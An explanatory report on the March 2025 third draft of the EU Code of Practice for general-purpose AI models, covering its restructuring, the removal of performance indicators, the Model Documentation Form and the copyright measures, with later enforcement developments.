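# The third draft of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (March 2025)

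## What the Code is and how the third draft reorganised it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments that AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many different systems. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code in 2024 and 2025 and published three drafts before the final text. In the third draft, of 11 March 2025, they split the Code into separate documents, merged some of its commitments and removed a layer of performance indicators. Critics accused the experts of giving in to industry, while industry thought the draft still asked too much.

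### What the AI Act asks of model providers

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider, meaning any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. It must also give information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. Finally, it needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect a rights reservation, which is a rightsholder's statement that others may not run automated analysis on its works. Providers of certain open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties but still need a copyright policy.

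Article 53(1)(d) also requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The AI Office prepared the template for that summary separately from the Code. In August 2026 many developers had still published only vague information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the most capable class. A model is presumed to belong to this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Its provider must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, which involves testing the model, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of such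 harm, including cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, loss of human control over a model, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear material.

These articles give little detail on how to comply. For example, they require a company to "put in place a policy to comply with Union law on copyright" but barely specify what the policy should contain. The EU usually turns legal duties into technical detail through harmonised standards, but none yet existed for these models. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice. The AI Office helps to bring these about and then assesses their adequacy together with a board of member-state representatives. The drafters described the Code as a possible bridge until a standard arrives.

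### What a signature is worth

In the preamble to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories accept that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance with the ...". They also accept that a gap in the Code does not excuse a provider of a model with systemic risk from dealing with that risk. Both clauses were already in the second draft.

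Signing the Code has practical benefits. The European Commission's questions and answers on the final Code, last updated in July 2026, state that the Code creates no obligations beyond the Act. For signatories, the AI Office focuses enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. In its guidance on signing, the Commission asks companies that do not sign to report their own measures and show how these meet the Act, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" against the Code. These companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

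So companies that refuse to sign the Code are still measured against it, which helps explain why people fought so hard over the wording of a voluntary text.

### Authors and timetable

The AI Office chose thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups, based on their expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright, with Rishi Bommasani and Céline Castets-Renard as vice-chairs. The other nine experts led the three groups on systemic risk, whose rules the drafters assumed would apply to a small number of companies. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the group on technical mitigation and Marietje Schaake the group on governance.

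The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) puts the number of stakeholders in the working groups and workshops at around 1,000; the Commission later put the total for the whole process at more than 1,400. The participants came from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders' organisations and national governments. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and unequal access to the drafters became one of the complaints about the process.

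The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) scheduled the third for the week of 17 February 2025. It appeared about three weeks late, on 11 March, and the chairs took written comments until 30 March. The final Code was due on 2 May, but the Commission published it on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties for new models began to apply on 2 August.

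### Signatories and enforcement

The Commission formally confirmed the Code as a compliance tool on 1 August 2025. Euronews reported 26 initial signatories that day (Kroet, 2025). Bertuzzi (2025) noted in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign and that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

By September 2026 the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had 21 full signatories: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Pleias, LINAGORA, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Another company, xAI, has signed only the part on safety and security and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The list gives no reason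 for being shorter than the original 26. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

For the first year, the AI Office presumed that signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment were acting in good faith, and it offered to help them. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers took effect. It can now demand information, evaluate models and order providers to reduce risks. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with providers as the "first tool of choice". Providers have until 2 August 2027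 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security, and more than 30 companies about copyright. Such requests are a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, interprets the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to mean that the AI Office now expects companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". In November, Uuk (2026) reported further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

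The July 2025 text still applied in autumn 2026. The AI Office has committed to reviewing it at least every two years, and a revised version would need new signatures. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, did not change the situation much. While the amendment was still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

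### From one document to four

The second draft was a single document of more than 60 pages that set out each commitment together with its details. In March the chairs split it into a short main document listing the commitments and three others containing the measures for transparency, copyright, and safety and security. These parts are called "sections" in the third draft and "chapters" in the final Code. A company that had no model with systemic risk could now ignore the safety and security document, and a rightsholder could go straight to the copyright one.

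The third draft reduced the number of commitments from 21 to 18. Two of the 18, on documentation and copyright, applied to all providers (with the open-source exemption for documentation), and the other 16 applied only to providers of models with systemic risk. The second draft also had two general commitments, so the whole reduction was in the systemic-risk commitments, which fell from 19 to 16. Most of their headings changed little or not at all. The table shows the headings that moved, based on the wording of the new commitments.

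| Second draft | Where the subject went in the third draft |
|---|---|
| 3. Taxonomy | II.3, on selecting and characterising systemic risks |
| 9. Risk evaluation | II.5, on deciding whether a risk is acceptable |
| 10. Evidence collection | II.4, on risk analysis, which includes model evaluations |
| 13. Development and deployment decisions | II.5, where the result informs the decision to go ahead |
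| 16. External risk assessment | II.11, "Independent external assessors" |
| 18. Whistleblowing protections | II.13, "Non-retaliation protections" |

The third draft dropped three headings but covers most of their subjects elsewhere, so the lower total is poor evidence that the chairs made the Code less demanding. Any real relaxation of the requirements would have to be in the measures.

The chairs said they had concentrated on streamlining the structure, clarifying, adding essential details and simplifying. They had good reason to, since they had admitted in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had spent their time on individual provisions "rather than ensuring all the parts of the Code seamlessly fit together". They also cited feedback, which included 354 written submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. They did not break these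 down by who had asked for what, so the figures don't show whose requests prevailed.

### The end of the performance indicators

The second draft had three levels. A commitment was a general promise, a measure was a step to carry it out, and a key performance indicator (KPI) was the evidence that a signatory had taken that step. The chairs gave a formula for how the levels could work together on a severe risk: if a provider finds that its model has capability X, it applies mitigations Y, which are tracked using KPIs Z.

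For example, the commitment on responsibility for systemic risk was number 14 in the second draft (December) and became II.10 in the third (March). In the third draft, a signatory promises to define who manages systemic risk at each level of the company, give those people appropriate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. Measures then set out the steps. The second draft's scheme would have put a KPI below each measure. A hypothetical KPI here might be the number of staff in the risk team, or a record of the computing power they have for tests. The third draft has nothing below the measures. The provider explains why its resources are appropriate, and the AI Office decides whether it agrees.

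The same commitment is number 8 in the final Safety and Security chapter, with three measures and no KPIs. In October 2026, more than a year after the final Code, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interpreted all three measures. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because the need for clarification was greatest there. That measure requires providers to assign four kinds of responsibility (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance). The paper also includes a detailed checklist, which is not a KPI but looks like an attempt to supply some of the detail that a lower level of the Code might have contained.

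Dropping the KPIs was a reversal. In December the chairs had called them preliminary, invited comments on them and said they expected more detailed ones in the final Code. They attributed missing KPIs to lack of time. Less than three months later they told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. The main document contains no explanation for this beyond the general aim of simplifying. The chairs' drafting principles cannot fully explain the change either. The chairs wanted to avoid unnecessary proxy metrics that companies could satisfy without reducing any risk, and a KPI can easily become one, but the second draft contained the same warning alongside its KPIs.

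The chairs instead offered sharper reporting duties. Under II.8, a provider writes a Model Report for each model with systemic risk that it puts on the market, documenting the results of its risk assessment and mitigation and justifying the decision to release. Under II.14, it regularly notifies the AI Office of how it is implementing the Code and answers follow-up questions in writing or in interviews. This is a serious substitute, and for a novel risk a regulator may learn more from a reasoned report than from a fixed indicator. But the company also has more choice over what evidence to provide. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on AI policy, raised a related worry in an open letter of November 2026. In Uuk's summary, the letter argued that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity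 to check those declarations.

Both of those reporting commitments, however, are in the safety and security part, so a provider with no systemic-risk model has no equivalent. I.1 commits it to giving the AI Office its model documentation on request, and I.2 to drawing up and implementing a copyright policy. The preamble mentions regular reporting by all signatories, but they only "recognise" its importance. The third draft therefore removed the KPIs for transparency and copyright without adding a general reporting commitment in their place, so what signatories must do in those areas depends almost entirely on the wording of the measures.

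## The Model Documentation Form: what it asks and who may see the answers

Commitment I.1 of the European Commission's third draft covers documentation and has three measures. Measure I.1.1 requires a signatory to have documentation ready when it places a model on the EU market. The documentation must contain all the information listed in the Model Documentation Form, a standard form introduced in this draft. The second draft had only a table of required information, with no set format for the answers.

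When the facts about a model change, the signatory updates the documentation and keeps the old versions until ten years after the model's withdrawal from the market. The second draft's documentation commitment set no such period. If a company built a hiring tool on a model in 2025 and a rejected applicant complains in 2028, an authority may need the old versions to see what the model's provider had documented in 2025.

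Under Measure I.1.3, signatories check the quality of the documentation, keep it as evidence of compliance and protect it from unintended changes. The measure encourages them to follow established technical standards but does not require an outside audit.

None of this applies to open-source models that meet the conditions in Article 53(2) of the AI Act. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) along with information on its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

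### Who may see the answers

The form has three columns to mark whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. It has no column for the public. Measure I.1.2 only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) complained that providers would have to disclose only "contact details". That is a fair description of what I.1 guarantees the public, but the second draft did not require providers to publish their documentation either.

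Authorities receive this information only on request, and national authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only items that are "strictly necessary" for the authority's tasks at that time. The draft's main example is a national authority checking a high-risk AI system that one company has built on another company's model.

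These conditions would make it hard for the AI Office to collect every form in advance and look for patterns, such as a rise in energy use across the industry. They also give a provider grounds to dispute a request. But the AI Office can ask for more than the form covers, since signatories also commit to supplying "necessary additional information". Anyone who receives the information, including any trade secrets, must keep it confidential under Article 78 of the Act and protect it against cyberattacks.

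The draft is less clear about whether downstream providers have to request the information. According to the introductory note, signatories should make information available to them "proactively", and the form uses the same word. But under Measure I.1.2, signatories publish a contact through which downstream providers can request access. The same measure then commits signatories to providing the information, without mentioning a request.

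One company could send its documentation to every new customer while another waited for customers to ask, and both could claim to be following the draft. The second approach is worse for small firms that don't know the documentation exists. But a provider cannot always know who is building on its model, especially if customers reach the model through another company's cloud service. The draft sets no deadline beyond requiring providers to act "in a timely manner".

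### What the provider fills in

The first block identifies the model. The provider gives its legal name, the model's name and family, and the dates of the model's first release and its release in the EU. It also gives evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash, which is a digital fingerprint of the model's files. If the model builds on other general-purpose models, the provider lists them and attaches or links to their documentation where it can.

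The block on model properties covers the architecture, the main design choices, the number of parameters, and the types and maximum sizes of input and output. The next block covers licences and every distribution channel, including how much access each one gives. The provider also lists any extra assets it makes available, such as training data or code.

In the block on use, the provider links to its acceptable use policy or states that it has none. It then describes either the intended uses or the prohibited ones, so a downstream provider might receive a list of prohibited uses with no statement of the intended ones. Similarly, the provider describes either the kinds of AI system into which the model can be integrated or those into which it should not be. This block also covers the hardware, software and other technical means that integration requires.

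In the training block, the provider describes the main stages and methods of training and gives the reasons for key decisions. In the data block, which is the longest, it ticks the types and sources of its data, states the amount, and describes how it obtained, selected and processed the data. It also describes any measures to deal with illegal or harmful content, personal data and bias. Each of these items includes the words "if any", so a provider that did nothing about bias can complete the form by saying so.

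For computation, the provider reports the number of operations used in training, how it measured them, and the training time in calendar days and chip-days. Dividing chip-days by calendar days gives the average number of chips in use. For energy, it reports the megawatt-hours used in training and the computation needed for a sample task once the model is running. If it cannot estimate the energy because a cloud company has withheld data, it states what kind of information is missing.

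Providers of models with systemic risk also describe the system architecture, evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and adaptations such as fine-tuning. They can leave out anything about the last three that is already in the Model Report.

### A worked example

The form includes sample figures to show the expected precision, such as 7.3×10^10 parameters (73 billion) and 1.5×10^13 training tokens (15 trillion of the word fragments that language models process). A provider whose model matched both figures would enter them as the total size and the amount of training data, and would also tick the band from 50 to 100 billion parameters.

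The form also requires a figure for training computation. It does not prescribe a formula, but a common estimate is six operations per parameter per training token, about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

6 × (7.3×10^10) × (1.5×10^13) ≈ 6.6×10^24 operations

The provider would enter 6.6×10^24 and describe the formula under "measurement methodology". This is about two thirds of the 10^25 threshold, so the Act's presumption of systemic risk does not apply. The provider would write "N/A" in the field for a detailed description of a systemic-risk model's architecture and skip the final block. The same model would reach the threshold if it were trained on about 23 trillion tokens.

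These numbers are realistic. The model card for swiss-ai's *Apertus 70B 2509*, an open Swiss model, lists 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 6.3×10^24 operations.

The form's sample for computation is much higher, at 2.4×10^25, so the samples do not all describe one model. An authority that received all three figures on a real form would have good reason to ask for an explanation. But many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the estimate needs the number of active parameters. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, using the total would overstate the computation by a factor of 20.

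### What disappeared after the second draft

The European Commission's December second draft required the number of active parameters, one of many items that the March form left out. "Authorities" in the table means the AI Office and national authorities.

| Item in the second draft | Who would have received it | What its loss means |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Authorities and downstream providers | Computation is harder to check, and running costs are harder to estimate |
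| Period of data collection | Authorities and downstream providers | It is harder to tell how up to date the model's information is |
| Required contents of the acceptable use policy | Authorities and downstream providers | The policy need not explain how the provider monitors use or when it can cut off access |
| Names of web crawlers, their operators and their response to robots.txt | Authorities | It is harder to compare the provider's account with websites' own records |
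| Names of annotation contractors, and the number and location of their workers | Authorities | An authority does not know whom to ask about how people labelled the data |
| Methods for handling copyrighted material | Authorities | The documentation no longer shows how the copyright policy works in practice |
| Share of data from each source | Authorities | A tick for web crawling could mean 1 percent of the data or 99 percent |
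| Owner and location of training hardware | Authorities | An authority cannot easily check figures with the data centre |
| Energy mix and carbon emissions | Authorities | Megawatt-hours alone do not reveal the effect on the climate |
| All tests and their results | Authorities | For ordinary models, the form contains no evidence of how well they work |

Some of this information remains elsewhere in a weaker form. For example, the provider still describes the "methods and resources" it used for annotation. COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) points out that information about crawlers moved to the copyright section, where signatories promise "reasonable measures" to inform affected rightsholders.

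Most of the losses affect authorities, though early criticism focused on downstream providers. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary from a platform for sharing open models, objected that downstream providers would no longer learn the composition of the training data. They could use this information to avoid testing a model on material from its training data. Under the second draft, they would have received a general description of the data, so this would be a real loss.

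Hugging Face also objected that only authorities would receive information on energy use, data safeguards and certain evaluations. The second draft had already reserved all three for authorities.

The March form also added size bands, which let a provider indicate roughly how large a model is without giving the exact number. It added suggested answer lengths, mostly between 100 and 300 words, which show how much detail the drafters expected. The other additions were a list of underlying models, which helps a company trace a fault to its origin, and the EU release date, which shows which compliance deadline applies.

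### The case for a shorter list

The best argument for cutting items from the form is that the Act does not require some of them. Annex XI, which sets the legal minimum for the technical documentation, requires the known or estimated energy consumption but not the energy mix or the emissions. Companies have a reason not to sign a voluntary code that requires more than the law does. A shorter form also takes less work to complete and keep up to date, and the AI Office can still request more information when it has a specific concern.

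Another argument for the cuts is that they protect trade secrets. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, used this argument against several items that had survived. The concern is reasonable for information that goes to downstream providers, some of which may be competitors. It is weaker for most of the items in the table, because only authorities would have seen them and the Act binds authorities to confidentiality. Requests for additional information are a limited substitute, since an authority needs to know enough about a model to realise something is missing.

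Removing the test results is the hardest cut to defend. Article 53(1)(a) requires the technical documentation to cover the model's testing process "and the results of its evaluation", and it also applies to models without systemic risk. A provider could therefore complete every field of the March form and still leave out the evaluation results that the article requires. Supporters of the shorter form can reply that Annex XI sets out detailed evaluation requirements only for models with systemic risk, but the annex is a minimum.

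### The form in the final Code

The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani), did not restore the items in the table. It made the form optional, although signatories must still document all the information in it. It also shortened the retention period, which now ends ten years after the model's release on the market. For a model released in 2025 and withdrawn in 2030, signatories must keep the old versions until 2035 instead of 2040.

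Other changes favour those who request information. The final Measure 1.2 refers to information "necessary" for the authorities' tasks, without the word "strictly", though the introductory note and the form keep that word. Downstream providers can ask for additional information they need to understand the model or comply with the Act, and the model's provider must normally answer within 14 days. The word "proactively" is gone from the introductory note but remains at the top of the form, so it is still partly unclear when a provider must act without a request.

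The final form also gives different recipients different levels of detail. For the model in the worked example, they would receive:

| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7.3×10^10 parameters | 50 to 100 billion | 50 to 100 billion |
| Training data | 1.5×10^13 tokens | 2×10^13 tokens | No figure |
| Training computation | 6.6×10^24 operations | 10^24 operations | No figure |

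A national authority with only the last of these figures could not tell how close the model was to the systemic-risk threshold.

The industry paper had asked that the amount of data be reported in ranges, and had argued that reporting the computation needed to run a model went beyond the Act. The final form keeps the computation item for both kinds of authority. A footnote justifies it as part of the "energy consumption of the model", which Annex XI covers. The extra items for models with systemic risk moved to Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter.

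Downstream providers receive the types and sources of the training data and a description of how the provider processed it, but not the data's main characteristics or the measures against bias. This could be a problem for a company that builds a tool for screening job applicants. The Act classes such tools as high-risk, and the company will be legally responsible for showing that its system complies, including on discrimination.

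*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) divides that task into 94 checklist items and 488 questions, some of which depend on information from the model's provider. One such question is whether the company can see how third-party components contribute to an applicant's score. The company can request more information or negotiate for it in a contract, but the provider can invoke trade secrets and usually has more bargaining power.

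### Public documentation in 2025 and 2026

Providers do not have to publish the form, and few if any seem to have published a completed one. The Apertus model card comes close in some respects. It has a heading for AI Act transparency documentation and the Code, and gives the model's architecture, parameter count, and the number of training tokens and chips. But Apertus's developers set out to make everything about the model open, so the card is a poor guide to what commercial companies will do.

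Even the mandatory public summaries of training data were scarce at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026.

*From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) uses 21 questions drawn from the final version of the transparency chapter and its form to score public documents on 39 models from 13 providers. Each answer could earn up to two points, and totals ranged from 18 to 38 out of 42. Providers did well on basic facts such as the model's name and architecture. They did worst on computation and energy, where the average score was 11.5 percent. For 33 of the 39 models, the researchers found no figure for the energy used in training.

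Companies that had signed the Code scored only slightly higher than those that had not, mostly on information for users, such as intended uses. Whether a company had signed was one of the 21 questions, which may account for part of the lead. The Code lets providers keep all of this information confidential, so the gaps are not breaches. It also encourages them to publish it, but this seems to have had little effect.

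## The copyright measures: what was cut, softened or added

Training a model involves copying large numbers of works, and copying normally requires the rightsholder's permission. Article 4 of Directive 2019/790 makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content. The exception applies only if the company has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not reserved the right to mine it. On the public web, rightsholders can make this reservation, or opt-out, with a machine-readable signal. Once a rightsholder has opted out, a commercial AI company needs a licence.

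Lawyers still dispute whether this exception covers training generative models. Advocate General Szpunar advised the EU's Court of Justice in November 2026 that training does involve copying protected works (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). But he considered the questions about training hypothetical in that case, so the Court may not settle the matter soon.

### From eleven measures to six

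The second draft had eleven copyright measures, and the third had six, under Commitment I.2. Peukert and Castets-Renard, who led the work on copyright, reduced the number by merging measures, and the third draft still covers all eleven subjects. The wording of the measures changed much more than the subjects they cover.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | 2.1: an "internal policy" for all phases of development | I.2.1: a policy "described in a single document" |
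| Summary of the policy | 2.2: "commit to making publicly available" | I.2.1: "encouraged to make publicly available" |
| Third-party datasets | 2.3: "copyright due diligence", with assurances and "random samples" | I.2.4: "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about robots.txt |
| Lawful access | 2.4: "reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure" it | I.2.2: "not circumvent effective technological measures" |
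| Piracy sites | 2.5: "reasonable and proportionate measures" to exclude "widely known" sites | I.2.2: "reasonable efforts" to exclude those "recognised as such by courts or public authorities" |
| Robots.txt | 2.6: crawlers that "read and follow instructions" | I.2.3: the same, plus later versions of the standard |
| Other opt-outs | 2.7: "best efforts", proportionate to size, on other machine-readable means | I.2.3: "best efforts" on standardised or "generally agreed" protocols |
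| Crawler information | 2.8: "making public adequate information" | I.2.3: "reasonable measures" to let affected rightsholders obtain it |
| Infringing output | 2.9: "best efforts to prevent an overfitting" | I.2.5: "reasonable efforts" against memorisation that leads to repeated infringement |
| Infringing use | 2.10: prohibit it in the terms of use | I.2.5: the same, except for open-source models |
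| Complaints | 2.11: about "unauthorised use of their specific works"; small firms exempt | I.2.6: about "non-compliance" with the copyright section; no exemption |

Rightsholders objected strongly to the third draft. STM's *Joint statement on the third draft*, issued on 28 March 2025 by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders, declared that "No Code would be better". Four days earlier, a German coalition had set out its objections in the *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme einer breiten Koalition von Urhebern, Künstlern und Rechteinhabern* from the Börsenverein, the German book trade association, but it asked for a further revision instead of rejecting the Code. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the rights of people who use copyrighted works, welcomed some of the changes and criticised others. The think tank Bruegel (2025) disagreed with the rightsholders and called the draft "still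 unnecessarily restrictive on copyright".

### Less information for the public

The second draft required signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy, the names of all their training crawlers, and the robots.txt features that rightsholders could use to opt out. The third draft made the summary voluntary. It gave publication as only one example of how to make the crawler information available, so a company could instead answer rightsholders individually.

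A robots.txt file addresses crawlers by name, so a newspaper that wants to appear in search results but stay out of training data has to know the training crawler's name before the crawler visits its site. The Börsenverein objected in its statement that the draft contained no duty to inform rightsholders in time.

STM's coalition went further and overstated the change, claiming that the draft had entirely removed transparency about how providers comply with opt-outs. Affected rightsholders could still obtain this information. COMMUNIA more accurately said that the second draft had met some of the rightsholders' needs without much burden on companies, and that the third moved backwards. One argument for the change is that the AI Act itself requires providers to publish only the summary of training content. COMMUNIA thought the Code could add to this, but acknowledged that a voluntary text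 can include only what providers are willing to sign up to.

### Third-party datasets

Companies also train on data that others have collected. For a private dataset, the second draft committed signatories to seek assurances from the supplier about the data's copyright status, lawful access and compliance with the copyright exceptions, and to check whether those assurances were plausible. If the assurances were insufficient, or the dataset was public, signatories had to assess the dataset from its description and random samples.

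The third draft replaced all this with a single requirement: the signatory had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that collected the web content obeyed robots.txt, for example by checking the supplier's website. The draft did not require the signatory to act on what it found. A company could learn that a crawler had ignored every opt-out, train on the data anyway and still comply with Measure I.2.4, although it might well be infringing copyright.

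The question also doesn't cover piracy. A dataset of novels from a pirate library would pass if the library's robots.txt file allowed all crawlers, whereas a random sample would probably have revealed recent bestsellers. The measure on piracy sites wouldn't help, because it covers only crawling by the signatory or on its behalf.

STM's coalition warned that the weaker measure could steer providers towards infringement, and the Börsenverein statement warned that companies could shift responsibility onto their suppliers. Both objections seem right. The difficulty of checking a huge dataset does not seem to justify a lighter duty, because the second draft had already ruled out a work-by-work assessment.

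### Lawful access and piracy sites

The third draft replaced a general commitment to make reasonable efforts to seek lawful access with an unqualified ban on circumventing technical barriers such as paywalls. This was stricter in one respect, because a signatory could no longer defend bypassing a paywall by saying it had made reasonable efforts. But Measure I.2.2 did not restrict crawling a site that had no technical barrier and that no authority had recognised as a piracy site.

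STM's coalition objected that the mining exception requires lawful access, and that respecting paywalls and avoiding a short list of sites does not meet this requirement. COMMUNIA preferred the new wording because it thought the old commitment could create a conflicting interpretation of "lawful" in EU copyright law. The term is ambiguous, and the Börsenverein statement mentions a debate over whether the directive concerns only how the miner gained access or also whether the site had the right to offer the work.

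The third draft replaced a vague test for piracy sites ("widely known") with official recognition in the EU or the wider European Economic Area. A planned public web page would link to the relevant lists, so companies would know exactly which sites to avoid. Their crawlers could still visit a new piracy site until a court or authority officially recognised it as one.

The German coalition pointed out that a rightsholder cannot place an opt-out on a pirate's website, so the directive gives no protection there. It proposed a firm duty to exclude piracy sites, with official recognition as only one way of identifying them. This would have been better for authors, but companies would have had to judge which sites without official recognition counted as piracy sites.

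### Opt-outs, and why "best efforts" may not be enough

Both drafts required crawlers to obey robots.txt. Signatories promised best efforts to respect every other kind of opt-out. The third draft no longer adjusted these efforts to the company's size, but it covered fewer opt-out protocols. A protocol had to come from a cross-industry standard-setting process, or be state-of-the-art, widely adopted and "generally agreed" in EU-level discussions, which had yet to take place.

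The chairs argued that the Code could mandate only opt-outs based on an international standard. COMMUNIA replied that the directive requires opt-outs to be machine-readable but does not require a standard, and that robots.txt was not designed for opting out of AI training. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that robots.txt is also unsuitable for music and video on third-party platforms, because the platform controls the file and the artist cannot edit it.

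A signatory could also keep to the Code and still break copyright law. *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, an analysis by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that the directive's rule on opt-outs is absolute. Suppose a photographer embeds an opt-out in an image file, and a magazine posts the image on a site whose robots.txt admits all crawlers. An AI company training in the EU makes its best efforts to detect such signals but misses this one. The company has kept its commitment under the Code, but if a court accepts the embedded signal as a valid opt-out, the exception never applied to that image and the company copied it without permission.

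The third draft's recitals stated that the copyright section "in no way affects" copyright law, and Measure I.2.3 preserved the right to opt out in any appropriate manner. The Börsenverein statement argued that companies would still treat the Code as their guide to lawful behaviour, so the drafters should have named the unresolved legal questions.

The same statement called for a strict rule that opting out of training must not make content harder to find in search engines. Both drafts only encouraged search companies to prevent this, a weak assurance for news sites that depend on search traffic.

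### Output and complaints

Overfitting is when a model fits its training data so closely that it can reproduce parts of it. The second draft targeted overfitting that could lead to infringing output "identical or recognisably similar" to protected works. The third draft instead targeted memorisation, and only where a model "repeatedly produces copyright-infringing outputs". It's unclear whether this would cover a model that copied a thousand different articles once each.

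COMMUNIA welcomed the change because measures against similarity can also suppress lawful uses such as parody, which has to resemble the original. COMMUNIA also supported exempting open-source models from the requirement to ban infringing uses in their terms, since a licence with that restriction would no longer qualify as open source.

The third draft required small firms to accept copyright complaints, which they had not had to do before, but it narrowed the grounds for complaining. A novelist who found her book in a training dataset, for example, could no longer complain simply that the company had used it without permission. She had to show that the company had breached the copyright section of the Code, and no measure required the company to resolve her complaint. STM's coalition called this an "empty gesture". The German coalition objected to a clause that let companies refuse "excessive"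 complaints, and wanted an effective way of settling disputes.

### Lost indicators and recitals

The second draft had 16 key performance indicators for copyright, seven of which did not apply to small firms. When the chairs dropped KPIs throughout the Code, they moved a few of the copyright ones into the measures:

- the single document setting out the copyright policy
- easily accessible information about the contact point for rightsholders
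- public notice that rightsholders can complain, though not the internal process for handling complaints

The deleted KPI that required companies to ban infringing uses in their terms of use had only repeated its measure, which stayed in the draft with the open-source exception. Most of the other deleted KPIs required companies to keep records of, for example, a supplier's assurances about a dataset, the piracy sites excluded from crawling or the steps taken against overfitting. Without these records, the AI Office would find it harder to check what a company had done. Companies still needed a single policy document addressing every commitment in the section, but it would describe what they intended to do and could not replace the records.

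The chairs also deleted several recitals. One had stated that any use of protected content needs authorisation unless an exception applies. Another had said that the duty to have a copyright policy applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which training takes place. Deleting the second did not change the law, because Recital 106 of the AI Act contains the same principle. But copyright is territorial, so a company that trains in California may not be infringing EU copyright there. For such a company, the Act's duty could be the main EU rule that protects opt-outs, and signatories would no longer expressly recognise that this duty covers training outside the EU. STM's coalition asked the drafters to make that coverage clear.

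The German coalition wanted to remove a recital that tied compliance to a provider's size, because Article 53(1)(c) contains no exception for small firms. But the second draft already had a similar sentence, and Recital 109 of the Act also calls for simplified compliance for small firms, without prejudice to copyright law.

### What the final Code changed

The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), has five measures and omits the dataset measure. COMMUNIA reports that the chair had considered dropping it after criticism from every category of stakeholder. Its removal is the clearest loss between the second draft and the final Code, and rightsholders who had complained that the measure was too weak ended up without one.

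Elsewhere, the final Code was often stricter than the third draft. According to Slaughter and May, the commitments to exclude certain piracy sites and to comply with certain other opt-out protocols became absolute. Signatories must also act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or they have already answered an identical one from the same rightsholder. Complaints must still concern breaches of the Code.

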